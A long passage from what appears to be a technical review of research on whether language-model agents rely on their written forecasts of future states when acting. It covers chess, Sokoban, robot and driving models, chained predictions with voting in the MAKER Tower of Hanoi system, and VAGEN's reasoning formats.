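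In another test, Qwen2.5-32B assigned a probability to every legal move, with or without first reading an explanation. When it read a short explanation from a different puzzle, the share of puzzles with the correct move among its top three fell from 42% to 26%. With a longer explanation that included calculations, also from a different puzzle, the share fell from 40% to 22%. Irrelevant reasoning can therefore change which moves a model prefers.

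These tests don't show what caused GPT-4.1-mini's original choices, because other models did the guessing and scoring. They also can't isolate the effect of forecasts. The strictest masking removed every mention of a square, including phrases that give a piece's location. Forecasts of chess positions consist largely of such phrases, so this masking deleted most forecasts along with the moves.

### Changing a drawn future

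*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) does edit the predicted future directly, but its model draws pictures instead of writing text. Trained on chess puzzles, the model takes a picture of the board and generates a video that marks its move, shows the resulting board, marks the opponent's reply, and continues for up to eight moves, counting both sides. It is a diffusion model that starts from noise and gradually refines all the frames together, so the later frames could influence the first move.

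After a legal move, the model draws all 64 squares of the board correctly in 94% to 99% of cases, depending on how far ahead it is drawing. The researchers then set the frames containing the opponent's reply to show either the reply that best refutes the model's move or a weak one. If the model used the drawn future to choose its move, a strong refutation should have led it to change the move. In both conditions, the first move changed in only 0.8% of 1,000 puzzles.

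The model's first move stayed visible during this test, which may have made it harder to change. The experiment therefore shows that the model doesn't revise a move when the future it draws looks bad, but it is weaker evidence about how the model chose that move. Learning to draw the future improved the first move, so predictions can help in training without guiding each decision.

The model's mistakes in predicting the opponent also tend to favour its own move. It predicted the opponent's best reply 51.4% of the time after a correct first move, but 28.6% of the time after a wrong one. After a wrong first move, the predicted replies gave the model's side a chance of winning that was, on average, 35.9 percentage points higher than the best reply would have given it. After a correct first move, the difference was only 3.8 points.

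The researchers call this "wishful thinking". A bad move is usually bad because of one strong reply, and a model that misses the reply when it chooses the move will often miss it again when it forecasts what follows. Relying more on the forecast would not have helped then. Language models could have the same problem, since the same network produces both the move and the forecast.

### Reasoning that redirects robots and cars

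The strongest evidence that written reasoning controls behaviour comes from robots. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied DeepThinkVLA, a model that receives a camera image and an instruction, writes brief reasoning, and then produces the robot's movements. They tested it in simulation on ten tasks, such as turning on a stove.

To corrupt a text, they replaced the objects it named with other objects. "Turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box", for example. They could do this to the instruction, the reasoning, or both. Each row in the table covers 600 attempts:

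| Instruction | Reasoning | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | What the model writes from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

In the last row, the researchers gave the robot the wrong instruction but inserted the reasoning it would have written for the correct one. This restored 47.8 percentage points of the robot's success rate, and all ten tasks improved, by 10 to 87 points. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that success would be 5 to 15 points below normal. It was 38 points below, so the correct reasoning only partly made up for the wrong instruction.

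Other robots may rely on their reasoning even more. Trinh and colleagues cite a test of another policy, GraspVLA, in which the reasoning and the instruction described different tasks. GraspVLA completed the task in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never completed the one in the instruction.

These robots clearly act on their reasoning. But the sample that Trinh and colleagues print contains no predicted state, only a description of where the stove and its knob are and a statement that the robot should turn the knob. When the instruction names the wrong object, the inserted reasoning is the only text that identifies the real task, so its benefit is unsurprising. In three other groups of tasks, where the scene determines more of what the robot has to do, corrupting the reasoning lowered performance by only 3 to 6 points.

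A forecast follows from the state and the action, so a capable enough model could work it out again from the rest of its context. A robot may need its reasoning to find out what the task is but have no use for a prediction of the next state.

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger effect in a driving model at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, using the company's own data. The model writes its reasoning and then chooses a direction or draws a path to a target. The researchers either replaced the reasoning with text that didn't fit the scene or kept it but changed the directions in it.

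| Reasoning | Choice of direction (F1 score) | Average error of the path |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 72.1% | 1.83 m |
| Text that doesn't fit the scene | 11.8% | 2.00 m |
| The model's own, with directions changed | 16.8% | 1.88 m |

The model became much worse at choosing a direction, but its path became at most 9% less accurate. This is probably because the reasoning can state a direction, which the model only has to repeat. The reasoning can't list every point on a path, so the model still has to work those out from the camera image. If so, much of the influence of written reasoning comes from the conclusion it states, and a description of the scene or of what will happen next may have far less effect.

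Reasoning that influences the action doesn't always improve it, either. Lin and colleagues trained another version of the model to choose first and explain afterwards, so the explanation can't affect the choice. It scored 74.5% on directions, slightly better than the version that reasons first. Reasoning first did help a weaker version of the model, which scored 68.9% with it and 63.7% without any reasoning.

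### Does the predicted state itself matter?

Predicted states probably affect the action in harder tasks. In *HalluWorld*, GPT-5.5 made reliable short chess forecasts only when it could reason in writing. If choosing a good move depends on a position that the model can't work out in its activations, the model has to use the position it wrote down. An experiment by Emmons and colleagues (2025), cited by Trinh and colleagues, supports this. When researchers forced a wrong intermediate step into a model's reasoning, its final answer followed the mistake. The experiment used text problems in which the model needed the result of the intermediate step, much as it would need a predicted state in a long plan.

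Most of the tasks in this section require little forecasting. An agent that can see a 9×9 grid may pick its next step without writing down where it will end up. Forecasts could therefore have no influence on actions in these experiments even if models depend on them on other tasks.

Chen and colleagues train their models to write traces that put the predicted board in its own labelled place, which would make a direct test easy. In the earlier Sokoban example, the plan is Down, Left, Down. We could leave the plan alone, replace the predicted board, and let the model write its answer. One informative replacement would show the result of a different move, Left. Another would be the edit suggested earlier, with the box stuck in the corner at (4,1).

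| How the model uses the predicted board | Answer if the board shows the result of Left | Answer if the board shows the box stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it and copies the plan | Down, Left, Down | Down, Left, Down |
| Treats it as a position to reach | Left | Moves meant to push the box into the corner |
| Uses it to check the plan | Possibly Down, Left, Down, since nothing has gone wrong | Something other than the plan |

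A model that uses its forecast to decide what to do should behave as in the last row. The researchers would also need to vary how detailed the plan is.

In the Sokoban version, no sequence of moves in the level can put the box at (4,1), so a model that knows the rules could recognise the edited board as a mistake and rightly ignore it. FrozenLake avoids this problem because the player can slip, so a board with the player in a hole next to the route is a possible result of the plan Up, Left, Left. If the model often switches to a safer route after reading such a board, but rarely does so after reading one with the player on the goal, then the predicted state is influencing its action.

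A simpler test, with no edits, would use the grid-world study's method to force an answer just before the model writes its predicted state and again just after. If the probabilities of the moves barely change, the forecast made little difference to that decision. The test would be most useful when the model predicts that its plan will fail, because a forecast that guides decisions should change the move there. The mail-server example from *Qwen-AgentWorld* looks like one of these cases, but nobody measured what the agent would have done if forced to answer before making its prediction.

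## Can predicted states be chained to search ahead or to divide a long task?

A model can predict one move ahead to see whether it is about to walk into a wall. But to find out that a push will make a Sokoban level unsolvable ten moves later, it has to use each predicted board as the starting point for the next prediction.

### How errors add up

If each prediction is right with probability $p$ and the errors are independent, a chain of $k$ predictions is entirely right with probability $p^k$. At the 78.3% accuracy of the Qwen agent's terminal forecasts, five in a row would be right about 29% of the time. At 99%, fifty in a row would be right about 61% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find the length at which the chance of a perfect chain falls to $s$:

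$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy of each step | Steps until a perfect chain is a coin flip |
|---|---|
| 78.3% | 3 |
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

Going from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny improvement on a test of single steps, but it makes the chain ten times longer.

The 29% figure is only illustrative, because the Qwen agent saw the terminal's real output before each forecast, and its forecasts could leave out parts of the state that an actual chain of forecasts would need.

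Errors are also rarely independent. If some tasks are easier than others, long chains succeed more often than the formula suggests. Suppose a model is always right in half of its sessions and right 56.6% of the time in the other half. Its average accuracy is still 78.3%, but it gets five predictions in a row right about 53% of the time.

Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely, as Sinha and colleagues showed with a simple task. On each turn, the model receives a word, looks up the word's number in a list in its prompt, and adds it to a running total. The total is a one-number state, and the rule for updating it never changes. Answering without reasoning, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

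Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the worse models did on turn 100. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. The decline isn't just old errors being carried forward, because an update counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the history contained no errors, which the researchers attribute to the length of the context.

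Models that reason before answering did not show self-conditioning, and they could take many more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432, while DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning, failed at four.

An agent that sees the real board after every move starts each forecast from a true state, so an error in one forecast doesn't carry over into the next one. Errors compound only over the moves that the agent plans between observations. But an observation comes too late to prevent an irreversible mistake, such as pushing a box into a corner, so agents most need long chains of predictions in tasks where such mistakes are possible.

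### A search tree made only of moves

A player searches by considering several moves, following each one for a few steps, and comparing the results. A language model can write such a search in its reasoning trace. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained chess models to do this and examined how RL changed the search.

The models first learned to predict moves in human games from the website Lichess. The researchers then made example traces for chess puzzles:

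1. They sampled several continuations of the position from one of their own pretrained models.
2. They merged continuations that began with the same moves, which gave a tree.
3. They wrote out the branches one after another, followed by the correct solution.

Each move in the traces is four tokens: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches, and a marker for special cases such as check. The traces contain no words or boards. The starting position and the moves leading to any point in the tree determine exactly one board state, but the model has to work out whatever it needs to know about that state from the moves.

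After SFT on these traces, the models were trained on puzzles with RL, with a reward only if every move they played was correct. Because the traces have a fixed format, the researchers could turn each one back into a tree and measure it. They did this for two small models, with 20 million and 50 million parameters.

RL improved the candidate moves in the trace, as ranked by the chess engine Stockfish. It also improved the replies the models predicted for the opponent, though by less. The models mentioned the correct move more often and became better at choosing the best of the moves they had considered. The better replies are encouraging because a search is only useful if it includes the opponent's strong replies, and the chess model that draws its predictions had shown "wishful thinking".

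The number of branches at each point rose, while the trees' maximum depth stayed roughly flat or fell slightly. The models also went back to earlier lines more often instead of finishing one branch before starting the next.

Shen and colleagues report that the models still struggled to find continuations of more than five moves. Their detailed measurements stop at four plies (a ply is one move by one player). At that length, few traces from the 50-million-parameter model contained the whole line, even after 1,000 steps of RL. This measure is lenient, because it requires the solver's moves to be right but accepts any legal reply from the opponent.

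The limit has at least two possible explanations. The models may lose track of the board as a line gets longer, since they have to reconstruct it from moves that nobody has played, or they may know the board and still fail to propose the right move. Counting illegal moves at each depth of the tree would help tell these apart, because the first explanation would be more likely if illegal moves became much more common further down.

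### Search with the board written out

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model that takes a board position and a move and writes the new position. It can then list the legal moves, each with an estimated chance of winning. The model learned only from game data, and a chess engine supplied the estimates in its training examples.

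Its predicted positions were correct 100.0% of the time on chess puzzles, to one decimal place, and 99.6% of the time on random boards that would never come up in a normal game. Even at 99.6%, ten predictions in a row would all be right about 96% of the time if the errors were independent.

The researchers used the model for two kinds of search. In external search, a separate program runs a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a standard method for game-playing systems. Each round has three steps:

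1. The program starts at the current position and follows moves that look strong or that it has rarely tried, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. It gives the model the previous board and the last move. The model writes the new board, the legal moves there, and their values.
3. The program passes the best of these values back up the tree and updates its estimates for the moves that led there.

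After a set number of rounds, the program picks a move. It never uses a chess engine or a copy of the rules, so the whole search runs on predicted boards. If the model's output breaks the required format, the program avoids that branch, but it cannot detect an incorrect board that follows the format.

More search raised the model's Elo rating within the tournament, from 1,367 without search to 1,435 with 100 rounds and 1,707 with 2,000. With 2,000 rounds, the model would be expected to win about 88% of the points against the version without search. But the method needs a model that has learned the transitions well. The model hadn't had enough training in tracking the state of the board game Hex, so the researchers had to use a game engine to supply the positions.

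In internal search, the model carries out the whole search in one response. The researchers trained it on search trees written out as text, so it learned to expand positions, update the board, evaluate the results and carry the values back to the start. In one example, the model first rates a move to d6 highest. It then follows its three best moves one step further and switches to a capture on g6, the only winning move. The written look-ahead appears to have changed the decision, although nobody edited the predicted lines to confirm this.

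With internal search, the model also played better when given a larger search budget, but Schultz and colleagues tested only searches up to four moves wide and two levels deep. Their results therefore don't show that writing the board lets a model search deeper than the models that write only moves. Their model is also more than 50 times the size of the ones whose search trees Shen and colleagues measured. A fairer test would train the same model on the same trees, with and without the boards.

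### A separate call for each prediction

A general-purpose language model can also serve as the simulator in a search, if a program prompts it with one question at a time. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method, RAP, which used LLaMA-33B, an early open model, in two roles with different prompts. As the agent, the model gives a probability for each possible action. As the world model, it receives a state and an action that the search program has chosen, so it has to predict forward from the action to its effects.

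RAP runs a tree search over these predictions. In a state $s$, it follows the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(c(s,a))}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated future reward, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state so far, $c(s,a)$ is the state that the action leads to, and $w$ is a weight. The second term is larger for results that the search has rarely visited, so the search keeps trying alternatives.

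In Blocksworld, part of the reward is the number of goal conditions that the predicted state meets. For example, a move scores higher if the model predicts that it will put the red block on the blue one and the goal requires this. The predictions therefore influence the choice of move by design, whereas it is hard to establish that they have any influence in an ordinary reasoning trace.

RAP solved an average of 64% of problems that took two, four or six steps, while the same model almost always failed when it reasoned in a single trace. But Hao and colleagues also gave RAP a program that lists the valid actions and another that applies the predicted changes to the state, and the search calls the model many more times than a single trace does. So we can't credit the whole improvement to the predictions.

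*Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, by Wang, Wu and Xu (2025), falls between RAP and an ordinary trace. Its equations describe a separate prediction for every available action. But in the prompt they print, the researchers ask the model to assess the state, predict the results of its two best candidate actions, and pick one, all in a single response.

In a sample from Sokoban, the model predicts that moving right will push the box onto the target and win. It also predicts that moving up will take the player to (3,2) without moving the box, which it calls a wasted step. A trace that only restated the model's plan would not include this second prediction. Both predictions cover only one move, so the model isn't chaining them.

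The agent, built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct, starts without the rules of the game. It writes its own rulebook from experience and trains with RL. Its success rate reached 84% in Sokoban, 97% in a version of FrozenLake without slipping, and 54% in Minesweeper. Wang and colleagues tested versions without the rulebook and without any reasoning, but these comparisons don't separate the effect of the predictions from that of the rest of the reasoning.

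### Dividing a task of a million moves

If a state contains everything that matters for the rest of a task, a model can continue from it without the earlier steps. A long task then becomes a series of short ones, each starting from the state that the previous one produced.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this idea to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. The player has to move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the last, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^D - 1$ moves with $D$ disks, or 1,048,575 with 20. The researchers cite earlier tests in which reasoning models had to write the whole list of moves themselves. Those models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more disks.

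Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call to a language model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the current state and the previous move. The model returns one move and the resulting state, which becomes part of the next prompt.

The strategy has two rules. If the previous move was not of the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg along, going from the last peg back to the first. Otherwise, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. With two disks and pegs numbered 0 to 2, the calls would go like this:

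| Call | State received (pegs 0, 1, 2) | Previous move | Move returned | State returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [2,1], [], [] | None | Disk 1 to peg 1 | [2], [1], [] |
| 2 | [2], [1], [] | Disk 1 | Disk 2 to peg 2 | [], [1], [2] |
| 3 | [], [1], [2] | Disk 2 | Disk 1 to peg 2 | [], [], [2,1] |

The position of the disks is not enough for this strategy, because the model also has to know whether the smallest disk has just moved. Including the previous move provides this information. In other tasks, the designer would have to work out what else the next step needs, because that step couldn't use anything left out.

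A model that writes the whole solution in one response can list the moves without ever writing a state. When the task is split across calls, the model has to predict the next state, because the next call has no other information about where the disks are. Short calls also avoid self-conditioning, since no call's input includes a long history of earlier mistakes. But a wrong state would still ruin every later step. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance of a million correct steps in a row is effectively zero.

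MAKER therefore samples several answers to each step and accepts one when it is $k$ votes ahead of every other. A vote includes both the move and the predicted state, so two answers with the same move but different states count as rivals. If votes are independent, each is right with probability $p$ above one half, and all wrong votes agree with each other (the worst case), the chance of getting all $s$ steps right is

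$$P = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

For the 20-disk puzzle, with a per-step accuracy of 99.9%:

| Lead required ($k$) | Chance of no errors in 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | Effectively 0% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs slightly more votes per step. Voting works because each call covers one step. If a call had to produce 10,000 moves at the same accuracy per move, only about one response in 22,000 would be entirely right, and finding answers that agree would take a very large number of samples.

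Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes and used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't produce a long reasoning trace before it answers. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Most steps needed only three votes.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but on a few steps they weren't. On one step, which took 18 votes, the third peg held a stack with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top. In the wrong answers that the researchers print, the model treats disk 14 as the top disk and moves disk 13 onto it. The model had repeatedly misread the current state rather than misunderstood the rules.

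MAKER reduces such errors by discarding suspicious responses instead of repairing them. It rejects any answer longer than 750 tokens, because the error rate rose to about 10% in responses longer than roughly 700. It also rejects badly formatted answers, including any whose predicted state doesn't contain each disk exactly once. This check catches a missing disk but not a disk on the wrong peg.

This is strong evidence that a system can chain a language model's predicted states over a very long task, but much weaker evidence that a model would do so in its own reasoning, because the researchers supplied the strategy, the division into steps and the voting. Each prediction is also easy, since the only change is that one number moves from one list to another.

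Voting works only if the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one, so it would help less when models tend to make the same mistake. If most samples leave out the same side effect, a common kind of error in *EnvSimBench*, the vote will select the wrong state, and requiring a larger lead will only increase confidence in it.

Meyerson and colleagues also tried letting the model divide the task. Some calls to the model generate ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and other calls are used to vote on these proposals. The system repeats this until the pieces are small enough to solve. It solved every test problem multiplying two five-digit numbers, and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

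### When agents get a perfect simulator

A perfect simulator should help agents a great deal if inaccurate predictions are the main obstacle to looking ahead. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, January 2026) tested this with nine models that can read images. The agents played FrozenLake and Sokoban, navigated rooms, and controlled a robot arm.

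Before taking any action, an agent could try it in a simulator, an exact copy of the environment that returned the true result and left the real environment unchanged. The table shows the share of tasks in which each model used the simulator at least once, and the model's average success rate with and without access to it.

| Model | Used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
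|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

Only the two GPT-5 models improved with the simulator, and only slightly. Llama 4 Maverick used it in almost every task, and its performance fell the most. GPT-5 improved most in the two grid games, where its success rate rose from 77% to 89% in FrozenLake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban. The reported rates suggest about 64 levels per game, so the Sokoban gain is roughly five more levels.

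In another condition, the researchers told the agents to simulate every action before taking it. On all four tasks, they performed worse on average than agents without the simulator. Agents that called the simulator more often tended to fail more often, but this doesn't show that the extra calls caused the failures, because an agent may simulate more when a task is hard.

Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the cases in which the simulator helped or hurt. Agents often repeated the same actions or kept revising their plans without making progress. The researchers conclude that the agents mainly struggle to decide when to simulate, how to interpret the result, and how to act on it.

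The design of the test may explain part of the decline. In the paper's printed algorithm, simulated and real actions count toward the same step limit, so an agent that simulates every action has about half as many real actions left. Each simulation also starts from the real current state, so an agent can't look more than one move ahead unless it puts several moves in one query. This makes the tool much less useful in a game like Sokoban. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and none is a Claude or Gemini model.

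The researchers also gave the agents a video generator as a simulator for questions about images. The generator was inexact, the agents rarely used it, and accuracy hardly changed for any model. The researchers noticed that agents mostly used simulation to confirm a guess they had already made, which can reinforce a wrong guess. They suggest having the agent propose several possibilities, simulate each one, and compare the results. RAP's search program already requires its model to do something similar.

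## What happens when a model must write the next state before it acts?

Agents often use a simulator badly when using it is optional. Developers can instead train a model to write a predicted state on every turn, so that it always has a forecast in its context when it writes its action. *VAGEN* compares five formats for the text before an action. Requiring a forecast alone barely changed the average score, but requiring both a description of the current state and a forecast raised it from 0.67 to 0.76. This gain is only weak evidence that the model simulates, because a format changes much more than whether the model predicts.

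### Five formats for one model

The researchers used RL to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that reads images as well as text. It had five tasks: Sokoban with one box, FrozenLake without slipping, finding objects in a simulated home, moving objects with a robot arm, and writing drawing code (SVG) that reproduces a picture. The formats differ in what the model writes before its answer:

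| Format | Text before the answer |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | None |
| Free reasoning | Anything |
| State estimation | The current state, then reasoning |
| Next-state prediction | Reasoning, then the predicted state |
| Both | The current state, reasoning, then the predicted state |

The model earns a format reward of 0.5 on each turn in which its output has the required parts, and a reward of 10 for completing the task. A Sokoban game lasts at most three turns, so the model can earn at most 1.5 points per game for format, but it can earn them long before it can solve puzzles. In this comparison, the reward doesn't depend on whether the forecast is right, although a later experiment in the paper adds a reward for correct forecasts.

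The Sokoban prompt for the last format includes a sample answer, which is lightly reworded here:

```
CURRENT STATE    The box is below the player and the target is below the box.
REASONING        Go down, then push the box down onto the target.
PREDICTED STATE  The player is above the box, and the box is on the target.
ACTION           Down, Down
```

The model writes its plan before its prediction, as in the traces that Chen and colleagues ask for, so it can copy its moves from the plan without using the predicted state. That state may be several moves ahead, since the model can make up to three moves per turn in Sokoban and five in the home. On the next turn, the model sees a new image and describes the state again, so it never has to rely on its own prediction.

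### The scores

The table shows the score after training with each format. The SVG scores measure how similar the drawing is to the original, and the others are success rates.

| Task | No reasoning | Free reasoning | State estimation | Next-state prediction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| FrozenLake | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Home navigation | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
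| Robot manipulation | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| SVG drawing | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Overall | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

Next-state prediction alone scores 0.01 higher than free reasoning overall, though the difference before rounding appears closer to 0.004 when calculated from the task scores. The average difference is small, but next-state prediction scores much lower than free reasoning in Sokoban and much higher in manipulation.

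The gain in manipulation comes entirely from one of its four subtasks, putting an object in a drawer and closing it. Free reasoning scored 0.00 on this subtask and next-state prediction scored 0.63, but they scored the same on the other three. None of the untrained models in the paper, including GPT-5, completed the drawer subtask. This subtask also accounts for about half of the overall gain from the format with both parts.

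All the manipulation scores are multiples of one eighth, so each subtask may have had as few as eight test attempts. If so, the gain from next-state prediction is five successful attempts.

The ranking of the formats also depends heavily on the manipulation results. Without them, the averages are 0.68 for free reasoning, 0.69 for state estimation, 0.64 for next-state prediction and 0.72 for both together. Next-state prediction alone is then worse than free reasoning, and state estimation no longer looks harmful.

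Some of the zeros probably come from failed training runs. With state estimation, the robot failed every attempt at all four subtasks, including two that it always completed with free reasoning. Describing the scene first is unlikely to cause so many failures by itself. Similarly, the model scored 0.24 in home navigation before any training, but 0.00 after training without reasoning.

Even without such failures, the scores seem to vary a lot. In an appendix, *VAGEN* lists free reasoning in Sokoban at 0.43 instead of 0.57. If 0.43 is the fairer figure, free reasoning's lead over next-state prediction there shrinks from 0.16 to about 0.02. We need several training runs per format before we can trust differences of around 0.16.

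### Does a forecast need a written starting point?

To predict the result of a move, a model has to know where things are now. A text-only model can read this from its prompt, but a model that sees a picture has to work it out. If it writes only the forecast, it has to locate the objects and apply the moves at the same time. Writing the current state first lets it read the positions from its own text and change only what the moves affect.

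We can check this explanation by looking at how much a forecast adds with and without a written current state:

| Task | Forecast added to free reasoning | Forecast added to state estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | −0.16 | +0.05 |
| Home navigation | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| FrozenLake | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Robot manipulation | +0.16 | +0.91 |
| SVG drawing | −0.01 | 0.00 |

Sokoban and home navigation fit the explanation, since the forecast helped there only when the model had also described the current state. Manipulation fits too, because the robot's prompt lists the objects' coordinates, so the model has much of the current state in text even if it writes none of it. (The +0.91 mostly reflects the failed state-estimation run.) The drawing task has no moves to simulate, and the forecast made no difference there.

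FrozenLake is an exception, because the model had to read the position from a picture and still did best with the forecast alone. This may be because forecasts are easier in that game, where only the player moves and a good plan ends with the player at the goal. A model can write that the player will reach the goal without locating anything in the picture.

Writing down the starting state also has a drawback, because the model may copy a mistake from it into the forecast. In one response printed with the Sokoban prompt, the model describes the target as being to the left of the box. It then forecasts that the box will end up on the target after the player goes up, down and left, and gives those moves as its answer. Although this text is correctly labeled as a forecast, it only lists the moves and says they will work, without describing the resulting board.

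### Words, grids and coordinates

The researchers also varied how the model writes states, using the format with both parts. Take the board from the first Sokoban example, which needs the moves Down, Left, Down, Right and is not the one in the sample answer above. Its starting position would look like this in each notation:

- **Natural language:** "The box is directly below the player, and the target is below and to the right of the box."
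- **Grid of symbols:** the six-line board itself, with one character per square.
- **Structured coordinates:** `player_position: (2, 2), box_positions: [(3, 2)], target_positions: [(4, 3)], grid_size: (6, 6)`

| Notation | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Robot manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Grid of symbols | 0.49 | 0.49 | Not tested |
| Structured coordinates | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.94 |

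*VAGEN* attributes the low scores in the two games to the model's difficulty reading exact positions from an image and its lack of experience with symbolic layouts. Coordinates did slightly better in manipulation, where the prompt supplies them, but that advantage comes from a single subtask and may be only one extra success in eight attempts.

Natural language is also easier because it can leave out details. In the prompt's sample answer, the box is "below the player", with no distance given. A single Down puts the box on the target if it is one square below, but the player needs Down twice if it is two squares below. The description is true in both cases, so the model has to get the distance from the image.

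The model did best with sentences, even though a grid or a set of coordinates can determine the next state exactly and a vague sentence can't. This makes the result harder to reconcile with simulation. If the model were calculating each new board from the one it had written, exact notation should help, provided the model could fill it in correctly. A 3-billion-parameter model looking at pictures may be unable to do that, whereas text-only agents can copy exact positions from the prompt.

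Notation can also matter for text-only models, although the available comparisons vary the notation of the board a model reads, not the one it writes. *LLM CHESS* (2025) found that OpenAI's o4-mini performed 15% better when the board used plain letters instead of Unicode chess symbols, and a further 6.7% better with the one-line notation FEN. Grok 3 Mini did about equally well with all three. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) found that an untrained Qwen2.5 model scored similarly with three text formats.

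That study also describes how notation can cause problems. Tokenizers merge some neighbouring characters into a single token, so three pawns written as "PPP" may share a token while other squares get one each. The model then can't find a column by counting tokens. If it has to write its forecast in such a notation, it may make mistakes unrelated to the rules of the game.

### What else a format changes

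The formats also differ in ways that have little to do with simulation:

- **Length.** Each required part adds tokens, which give the model more computation before it answers. *VAGEN* doesn't report how long the traces were in each format.
- **Content.** A required forecast may prompt the model to mention the goal or the obstacles, which could help even if the forecast is wrong. Free reasoning may also contain forecasts already, so the comparison isn't between predicting and not predicting.
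- **Exploration.** A format changes what the model tries early in training. In the drawer subtask, where free reasoning never succeeded, a few lucky successes could have given RL something to reinforce.
- **Later turns.** The model can still read an old forecast after it sees the result. *PreAct* (2024), an early prompting method, relies on this: the agent predicts what it will observe, then reconsiders its plan if the real observation is different. A forecast used this way improves the next action, not the one it was written for.

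The model may also stop doing much reasoning in the required text. As training went on, its responses became short and formulaic, with or without the extra reward for correct descriptions and forecasts. One late sample in Sokoban predicts only that the player will go right and then push the box right onto the target. Another has the same wording, with "left" in place of "right".

### Controlling for length and content

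The best test of length and content comes from a text-only task that doesn't require forecasts. In Mouseli and Moayedi's *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), a language model agent has to archive the unlocked log files in a small file system without touching the locked files. Occasionally, the agent is told that a file's lock has been switched, but not whether the file is now locked. It can always work this out from the history in its prompt.

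The researchers saved 400 decisions for each of two models and varied the text that came just before the command. The table shows how many of the attempts to move or delete a file were aimed at a locked one:

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 40% |
| Dots, as many as the tokens in the model's own reasoning | 47% | 40% |
| Reasoning from a different episode | 82% | 40% |
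| A correct table of every file's lock and location | 32% | 16% |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

The dots hardly helped, so length alone doesn't explain the benefit of reasoning here. But they are an imperfect control for computation, because the model can't store intermediate results in them as it can in words. Each percentage also comes from only 25 to 128 attempts, because most commands didn't try to move or delete anything.

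More surprisingly, seeing the correct state in the table of locks helped the models much less than reasoning about what to do with it. They often moved files that the table listed as locked. They also attempted more moves, so the total number of violations hardly changed for Qwen3.5-9B and rose for Qwen3-8B.

Mouseli and Moayedi then took pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when it used its own reasoning, but it did so in 43 of 114 pairs when given the reasoning written for the unlocked version. Editing only the statements about the lock changed the move in just one pair. The models seem to follow the plan in their reasoning more than the state written beside it. If the same is true of the formats in *VAGEN*, a forecast placed after the plan may have little influence on the answer.

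An agent's earlier notes can also mislead it if it doesn't reason again. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked before it was told in a new message that the file was now locked. When it answered without new reasoning, it moved the locked file 31 times with its notes in the prompt and 10 times without them. These notes described the file's state when they were written, but a wrong forecast could mislead the agent on a later turn in the same way.

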